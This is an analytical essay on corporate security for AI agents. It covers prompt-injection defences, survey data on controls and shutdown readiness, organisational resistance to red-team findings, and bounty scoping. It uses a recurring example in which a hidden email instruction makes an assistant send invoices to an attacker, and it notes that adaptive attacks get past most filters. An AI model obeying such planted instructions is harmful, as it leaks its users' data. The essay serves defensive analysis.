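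Nobody has yet tested CaMeL and similar designs as thoroughly as Nasr and colleagues tested the 12 defences. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* points out that their good results come mostly from tests against fixed attacks, as the 12 defences' results once did. Five of the people who broke those defences also helped design CaMeL, which was not among the 12. There is still some reason to expect CaMeL to hold up better, because an attacker facing a fixed rule about recipients has to find a harmful action that the rule allows, while getting past a filter only takes wording that the filter misses.

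So a company can buy products that make attacks succeed less often, but someone has to design the limits on the damage a successful attack can do. That work mostly involves permissions, data flows and approvals, which identity staff and application security engineers already handle. A company that buys a finished assistant can't rebuild it around CaMeL, but it can restrict the assistant's accounts and tools, and it may be able to put a system like Progent between the assistant and those tools.

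### How many organisations use these controls

Most companies have written rules for AI, but far fewer have added technical controls. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) reports on a survey of 113 CISOs, which IANS ran with the recruitment firm Artico Search:

| Measure | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Separate AI policy | 66% |
| Register of approved AI tools | 60% |
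| Prompt logging and monitoring | 31% |
| Prompt-injection detection and defences | 19% |
| AI-specific red teaming and adversarial testing | 16% |
| Filtering of the model's output | 15% |
| Access reviews that include non-human identities | 14% |

With 113 answers, chance could move the 19% figure by about seven points either way. Still, it is consistent with BCG's finding that fewer than a fifth of security leaders had a tool to detect prompt injection. IANS also found that 71% had not yet done any adversarial testing of their AI systems and that 37% did not consider it a current priority. If all of that 37% are among those who have not tested, about a third of the CISOs consider testing a priority but have not started.

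The figures cover design less well. A company that never gave its assistant a send-mail tool is better defended against the invoice attack than one with a filter, but the table doesn't measure this. The closest measure is the 14% whose access reviews include non-human identities. Many of these identities have nothing to do with AI, but a company that never reviews them is unlikely to notice that an agent has gained permissions it doesn't need.

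Companies also seem unprepared to stop an AI system that goes wrong. In its AI Pulse Poll, ISACA (2026) asked more than 3,400 people in audit, governance, security, privacy and related jobs how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. More than half (56%) did not know, 32% thought it would take no more than an hour, and 7% thought longer. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly.

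Respondents who answered "don't know" may work in organisations where someone else could do it. A privacy lawyer or an auditor, for example, may not know how the SOC suspends an account. The 12% figure is more worrying, though some respondents may also be unaware of tests that take place. To halt the email assistant, someone has to suspend its account, cancel its access to the mail server, stop any tasks waiting to run, and tell the finance staff how to work without it. A team that has never practised this may find that the assistant shares an account with the payroll system.

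Human approval is not widespread either. In the same poll, 36% said people approve most AI actions before they happen, 26% said people review some afterwards, and 20% did not know how their organisation oversees AI decisions. Many AI actions may be trivial, such as suggesting a subject line, so the low 36% figure is not necessarily bad.

### Neglect, immature tools or a reasonable judgement

IANS attributes the low use of technical controls mainly to their difficulty and immaturity. One of its advisers, Adrian Sanabria, says useful red teaming of a company's own AI systems takes a lot of custom work, and that companies should automate it and repeat it with every release. In Pentera's survey, many executives named missing tools or unclear testing methods as a main barrier, which fits this explanation. IANS and Pentera both sell help with these problems.

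Low use of detectors and output filters may also reflect good judgement. Adaptive attackers get past most of them, false alarms can overwhelm a SOC, and many chatbots can't do much harm. When Schulhoff wrote his post, he knew of no really damaging attack of this kind. A CISO who spent the money on restricting agents' permissions instead would score badly on IANS's list but could leave the organisation better protected.

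Immature tools are a weaker explanation for the other gaps, because security teams have kept logs, reviewed accounts and rehearsed shutdowns for decades. Only 31% of organisations log prompts, though even Schulhoff, who sees almost no value in guardrails, calls observability "very important". Some companies may have held back because full prompts contain private messages, or because the supplier of a finished assistant doesn't give them access to the prompts. Those reasons don't apply to a shutdown test, which needs no new product and puts no private data at risk.

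Delay probably explains part of the gap. Many companies introduced AI before their security teams had any rules for it, and writing a policy is quicker than building a logging system. ISACA's figure for formal AI policies was ten points higher in 2026 than a year earlier, so technical controls may follow.

A company can reasonably decide to do nothing about an AI system, but only if it knows what the system can reach. In IANS's survey, 40% of respondents had no formal register of approved AI tools, and only 23% periodically checked their AI inventory. The survey also found that 74% of AI environments drew data from external sources through plug-ins and similar connections. Some of those sources are trusted suppliers, but others may carry text that an attacker can write. An untested shutdown process matters little for a simple chatbot but is hard to defend for an agent that reads mail from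 strangers and can send money. Neither IANS nor ISACA separates companies that use such agents from those with a simple chatbot.

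## How resistance to the wider remit plays out

Companies sometimes leave a control out without anyone having weighed the risk. A product manager may invite the testers too late, an executive may approve a policy but no staff to enforce it, or an analyst may send a report back as another department's problem. Most of these people have reasons worth taking seriously, and a remedy that ignores those reasons is unlikely to work.

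### Tests that come after the product is built

Product teams mainly fear delay. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) describes how this fear affects testing, based on 17 interviews in China with people who test generative AI or work closely with testers. The researchers used the first two interviews to refine their questions. In 11 accounts the red team started work after developers had built the software, and in four it started just before public release. If nobody is counted twice, these accounts cover all 15 remaining interviews.

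A serious finding at that stage can mean rebuilding the product. One tester said that by the fifth day of a test, his boss was hinting that the red team should let the "blue team", the defenders, win to "avoid a lot of potential trouble later on". Another tester worked on weather-prediction software. Leaders at first liked the fake disaster reports his team produced and thought of using them to promote the product on social media. But the testers also got into the system behind the product and paused its weather sensors. The defenders could not fix the weakness because it lay in the system's basic design. The leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

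Ren and colleagues use the term "organisational resistance" for a company opposing or delaying a change that a red team's findings call for. They attribute it partly to the money already spent on the design and partly to the red team being seen as disruptive.

Product teams have a better case than these stories suggest. Suppose hostile emails would cost a company $40,000 a year on average, and replacing its email assistant's general send-mail tool with a restricted one would cut this to $1,000. At the design stage, the change takes an engineer two days and costs $2,000. A week before launch, it takes six weeks of rebuilding and costs $60,000, including the benefits the company loses by waiting. The change saves $39,000 a year, so a manager who looks one year ahead could reasonably launch the product as it is. Over two years it saves $78,000, which is more than the rebuild costs. The manager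 could also launch the assistant with sending switched off and add the restricted tool later, which avoids most of the delay.

That reasoning depends on an honest test report. If testers let the defenders win, the executive who accepts the residual risk doesn't know what that risk is.

The study is weak evidence of how often this happens in corporate security. The interviewees were 26 on average, and more than half had tested AI for less than a year. Of the 15 in the main study, five were university researchers and six worked on AI risks inside technology companies. The others worked for outside testing firms or on government projects. Ren and colleagues also excluded people whose work did not concern harm to users, including two who tested AI systems in textile factories. Protecting a factory's systems is closer to a security team's normal job. The researchers heard mostly from testers,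 who may not have known why their managers acted as they did. However, some of the IBM developers interviewed had put off work on risks under time pressure, which is consistent with the study's findings.

### Short lists and familiar attacks

A company can also accept testing but make it too limited. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees checked a social media platform's comment-writing bot for banned keywords, and his team discussed nothing beyond its assigned list. An outside expert tested a government chatbot against a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms. An engineer at an online retailer said her company would "aim to be the second least" compliant in the industry on AI safety, because regulators were unlikely to single it out and stricter safety would make the product worse for customers. Ren and colleagues call this pattern "organizational mediocracy".

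The keyword lists partly reflect Chinese content rules. A company elsewhere could similarly narrow a test by running a vendor's standard set of hostile prompts and recording a pass.

A small team can finish a fixed list of tests, a regulator can compare companies that use the same list, and a developer can repeat it after every change. Fixed lists are a reasonable minimum, but they give little information about how a system would handle an attacker who rewords a prompt after each refusal.

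Familiarity can unintentionally narrow a test. One interviewee said that testers who know how developers trained a model look for bugs in the training and become less creative. Ren and colleagues call this inertia. They give the example of a manager who told testers to use their imagination, because engineers would already have fixed any attack documented online. That assumption is fair for SQL injection in a well-maintained website but poor for adversarial prompts, because a fix often blocks one wording and leaves the weakness in place, as with Copilot before EchoLeak. Testers should therefore retry published attacks with new wording, even if the result looks unoriginal.

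### Work that security staff did not expect

Some resistance comes from security staff themselves. In 2020 an analyst could call attacks on models "futuristic", and an analyst today whose company has one simple chatbot could still sensibly rank them below ransomware. Most teams are also short of people, and the easiest way to limit the new work is to test the login page, cloud settings and permissions, and leave the model's behaviour to whoever built it. Even Microsoft's AI red team at first looked mostly for traditional security flaws and ways to fool older kinds of model, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues.

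Part of the wider job is unpleasant. To find out whether a chatbot will write racist propaganda, a tester has to ask for it, often while posing convincingly as a racist, then read the answer, document it and try again. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues call this "interactional labor" in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) and compare it with content moderation. Moderators review disturbing material that other people have made, whereas red teamers help to make it.

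That difference may add guilt to the distress. *AURA* (2024), a study of people who work with harmful AI content, found that the better someone was at red teaming a model, the worse they could feel about having made it produce harmful output. One participant had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how their writers used language. Pendse and colleagues also cite an experiment in which volunteers gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. The volunteers knew the learner wasn't real but showed physical signs of stress, even when it communicated only by text. The experiment is evidence of short-term stress, not lasting illness, and the volunteers were not red teamers. Reactions also vary. People who red teamed models for Anthropic felt positive about the work.

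Employers have reason to take the hazard seriously. According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), repeated exposure to traumatic material at work is among the diagnostic criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, and content moderators have relied on this in lawsuits against their employers. Most major platforms now offer moderators mental health support and limit their exposure to the worst content.

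The testers Ren and colleagues interviewed had much less support, and most of their companies offered no formal psychological help. One woman said that men uncomfortable with reviewing AI-generated pornography had been reassigned or had left, and that managers had gradually given all of this work to women. Testers who object may have little influence. One project had six junior red teamers and 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

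Pendse and colleagues suggest that red teamers borrow protective habits from actors, therapists, conflict photographers and moderators, but they did not test whether these habits help. A company can avoid much of the strain by defining the job narrowly, because a penetration tester who tries to get invoices out of an email assistant may never see violent or sexual content. It is reasonable for security staff to accept that job but refuse one that involves such content.

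### Whether offensive output is a security matter

Software suppliers often make a similar distinction. Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) have published rules for sorting reports about their AI products, and SecurityWeek describes Google's. Open WebUI, a project that makes software for using language models, sets out its policy in *LLM Output Unpredictability*.

| Supplier | A hidden instruction makes an agent leak a user's data | A user gets a model to write something offensive |
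|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Security vulnerability: "critical" if the victim does nothing, "important" if they have to click | Content issue, in or out of scope, with no severity rating |
| Google | Eligible for its AI bounty | Outside the bounty; users report it through the product |
| OpenAI | Eligible for its safety bounty if the attack works at least half the time | Out of scope if the result is only rude language |
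| Open WebUI | Vulnerability only if the attack exploits a flaw in its own code or controls | Not a vulnerability |

Google says a reward programme is the wrong format for handling problems with content, and Open WebUI says no change to its code could make a model's output predictable. An analyst who refuses to treat a rude chatbot as a security incident can therefore point to several suppliers that agree.

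They agree less about the stolen invoices. Microsoft would treat the theft as a security vulnerability, while OpenAI would start with its safety programme, although its two bounty teams can pass reports to each other. Open WebUI might reject the report, because its policy excludes cases in which someone persuades a model to misuse a capability it already had. The project argues that a model can do no more than the user it acts for, but that limit doesn't protect the invoices if the employee's account can send all of them.

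OpenAI's 50% threshold is also a poor guide for customers. It saves reviewers from investigating attacks that worked once, but it would also exclude a hidden instruction that works 2% of the time, which could still be useful to an attacker who sends enough emails.

A company that copies any of these rules also needs to decide who handles the problems they leave out. If a customer tricks a chatbot into insulting them and posts the result, the communications department may be the right team to respond, but it will probably need the security team's help to find the conversation in the logs. It would help to have a single address for all AI reports and someone responsible for passing each one to the right team.

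### Executives who want AI in use

Executives often resist by giving other work priority, including other work on AI. In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, Bromiley (2026) reports on a SANS survey of 57 senior security leaders. Of these, 63% (about 36 people) said their priority had shifted over the past year toward using AI for defence, and 16% (about nine) said it had shifted toward protecting against AI-enabled threats. The rest reported no change or did not separate the two.

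Neither figure measures how much effort went into protecting the organisation's own AI systems. A CISO who had spent the year restricting agents' permissions had no clear way to say so. The two answers also overlap, since a company that buys an AI tool to catch AI-written phishing is doing both. The survey's 14 sponsors (SANS Institute, 2026) include Google, Microsoft and several security vendors that sell AI tools for defence. The result does show that AI for defence competes strongly for leaders' attention, and Bromiley considers that a reasonable choice. If such a tool saves analysts time, they could spend some of it securing the company's agents.

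Pressure to adopt AI also comes from boards. Splunk's *The CISO Report* (2026), based on a survey of 650 CISOs, says boards are mandating AI across their companies. When asked about obstacles to working with other executives, 85% of the CISOs named low cybersecurity knowledge among the non-technical ones. Splunk sells security monitoring software, and it surveyed only CISOs, so the report lacks the other executives' view of the obstacles.

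In KPMG's *2026 Cybersecurity & Technology Risk Survey* (2026), Michael Isensee, a partner at the consultancy, says many companies still see the CISO as a "business blocker", so projects go ahead without the CISO. This is his own judgement, not a result from the 310 security leaders KPMG surveyed, but it would help explain why so many of ISACA's respondents have had no part in AI projects.

The complaint can be justified. Suppose a company launches 200 small AI tools a year and the security team takes three working days to review each one. The reviews would take 600 working days, or almost three people's full time, and most of the tools might have access to nothing valuable. An executive who skips the review for a chatbot that answers questions about the canteen menu does no harm, but skipping it for an agent that reads outside mail and can make payments is risky. The security team could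 tell the two apart in minutes by first asking a few questions, such as whether the tool reads text from strangers and what it can change.

### Policies without enforcement, and bans

When executives want both adoption and reassurance, they may approve a policy and do nothing further. SANS also surveyed 536 practitioners, and 76% said their security team had a role in governing the company's AI, up from 68% a year earlier. The share with a formal AI risk programme rose only from 35% to 36%. One respondent said the role was to "draft governance and provide advice for leadership to ignore."

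Half of the 57 leaders reported a formal programme. Bromiley is too confident in calling the 14-point gap between leaders and practitioners a "real perception difference" because SANS asked both groups the same question. The two groups may work for different companies, and with so few leaders the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 28 points. The figures also don't support Bromiley's statement that some leaders claimed both a formal programme and a policy still in its early stages, since the two shares, 50% and 44%, add up to less than 100%.

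A written policy still has some value before anyone can enforce it. Careful employees can follow it, and the security team can cite it when asking for money. In the SANS survey, however, 43% of practitioners named internal risk management as the main reason for governing AI, compared with 24% who named board concern and 24% who named regulation. Bromiley points out that programmes a company starts for its own reasons are easier to postpone. Ren and colleagues' interviews show the opposite weakness in outside rules, which kept the tests going but limited what testers looked for.

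A ban is the easiest policy to write. Chris Cochran, who leads AI security at SANS, says the most common mistake is treating a blanket block as risk management, and that blocking drives AI use "into the shadows". He gives no figures for how many employees evade bans. Security teams may not be well placed to insist on a ban, because 39% of the practitioners said their organisation used generative AI for security tasks informally, with no policy.

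A short ban can still be sensible. If a company doesn't know which AI tools its staff use and has nobody to check them, a ban at least stops employees who follow the rules from pasting in customer records while the company finds out. The ban is easier to defend if it has an end date and staff have an approved tool for the same work. Without these, employees with deadlines have a strong reason to use AI tools on their own phones.

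### CISOs who answer for other people's decisions

Some CISOs resist the wider remit because they expect to be blamed for choices they did not make. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey by Trellix, a security vendor, of 600 CISOs at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Of these, 92% said their accountability for insider incidents had grown this year, 69% worried about their own liability, and 74% said their board did not clearly understand the risk.

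An insider incident is one caused by a person or system with legitimate access. At 95% of the companies Trellix surveyed, at least one such incident in the past 12 months was linked to an AI agent or other autonomous system, though that figure includes minor cases. On average, these systems accounted for 28% of insider incidents, careless people for 43% and deliberate abuse by people for 29%. Trellix did not ask about adversarial prompts, and its figures don't show how much of the worry about liability comes from AI, let alone from prompt injection.

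In Splunk's survey, the share of CISOs concerned about personal liability for security incidents rose from 56% to 78% in a year, and 96% now said they were responsible for AI governance and risk management. But few respondents to Acuvity's survey gave the CISO or security organisation primary responsibility for AI security. Both results could be true if CISOs write the rules and sit on the committees while somebody else decides what to deploy. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) warns that CISOs in this position could take the blame for incidents they can't prevent, and cites experts who want CISOs' authority to match their accountability.

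A CISO in that position has an incentive to be too cautious. The head of finance gets the credit if the department's email assistant saves staff 1,000 hours a year, but the CISO may have to explain what went wrong if it sends invoices to a thief. The CISO may then refuse to let the assistant send email, demand more paperwork than the risk warrants, or ban the assistant. A more relaxed CISO at a healthcare company told Deloitte that trying to prevent every compromise would make it very hard to get business done.

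A CISO has a good case for refusing to be the named owner of a decision they can't change. Signing for it gives the company no extra control and gives the head of finance less reason to think about the risk. The refusal goes too far if it extends to testing the assistant or watching its logs, because the security team can do both regardless of who makes the decision.

### Remedies and their results

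The fall in vulnerabilities that Microsoft reported for Windows Vista is still the best measured support for building security into a product from the design stage. The same process should help with an AI product's weak isolation and excessive permissions, but it won't make the model resist hidden instructions. Ren and colleagues recommend testing throughout development because they expect testers to face less hostility while the design is still changing, though they did not compare companies that test early with those that test late.

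Automated tests on each release also have some measured results, mainly from Anthropic. In its reports, the stronger version of Shade beat Claude Opus 5 far more often than the earlier version did. Automation can therefore find weaknesses that an earlier test missed, but a pass depends heavily on the attacker used. Anthropic is a supplier with its own researchers, and Ren and colleagues' interviewees had less success with automated tools. Eleven of 15 had high hopes for the tools but did not rely on them, complaining that they were inaccurate, performed badly or did not fit their needs. One tester did better with ChatGPT, which he used to turn a few pieces of convincing misinformation into many. His colleagues adopted the method, and he said the red team then began to lead the exercises instead of the blue team. He gave no figures, but his account suggests that automation can give a small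 team more influence as well as more tests.

The support for named decision rights is mostly advice. Deloitte recommends them, along with rehearsing cases such as a prompt injection attack. It suggests useful measures, including the share of agents with a named owner and the time it takes to cancel an agent's access, but it reports no company's results before and after the change. IBM surveyed about 1,000 executives and found that shared AI governance was associated with greater security resilience and better operational performance. However, IBM sells security and AI services, and the correlation may arise because well-run companies are better at both governance and performance.

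Placing security engineers in AI teams could plausibly help, but these studies don't measure its effect either. An engineer who attends the first design meeting can question the send-mail tool before anyone builds it. But after a year with the developers, the engineer may share their assumptions, which is the inertia Ren and colleagues describe. A company could get the early advice and limit this problem by having someone else run the final test, much as Microsoft keeps its AI red team separate from its product developers.

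Companies could learn more from records that take little effort to keep. For each AI product, the security team could note when it first saw the design, how many serious problems it found, how many of those the developers fixed before launch, and how long the launch was delayed. The number of problems found would be misleading on its own, because better tests find more. If products reviewed at the design stage launched with fewer serious problems unfixed and were delayed no longer than others, product managers would have a reason to invite the security team earlier. Companies would have to compare similar products, since managers may send the simple ones for review first.
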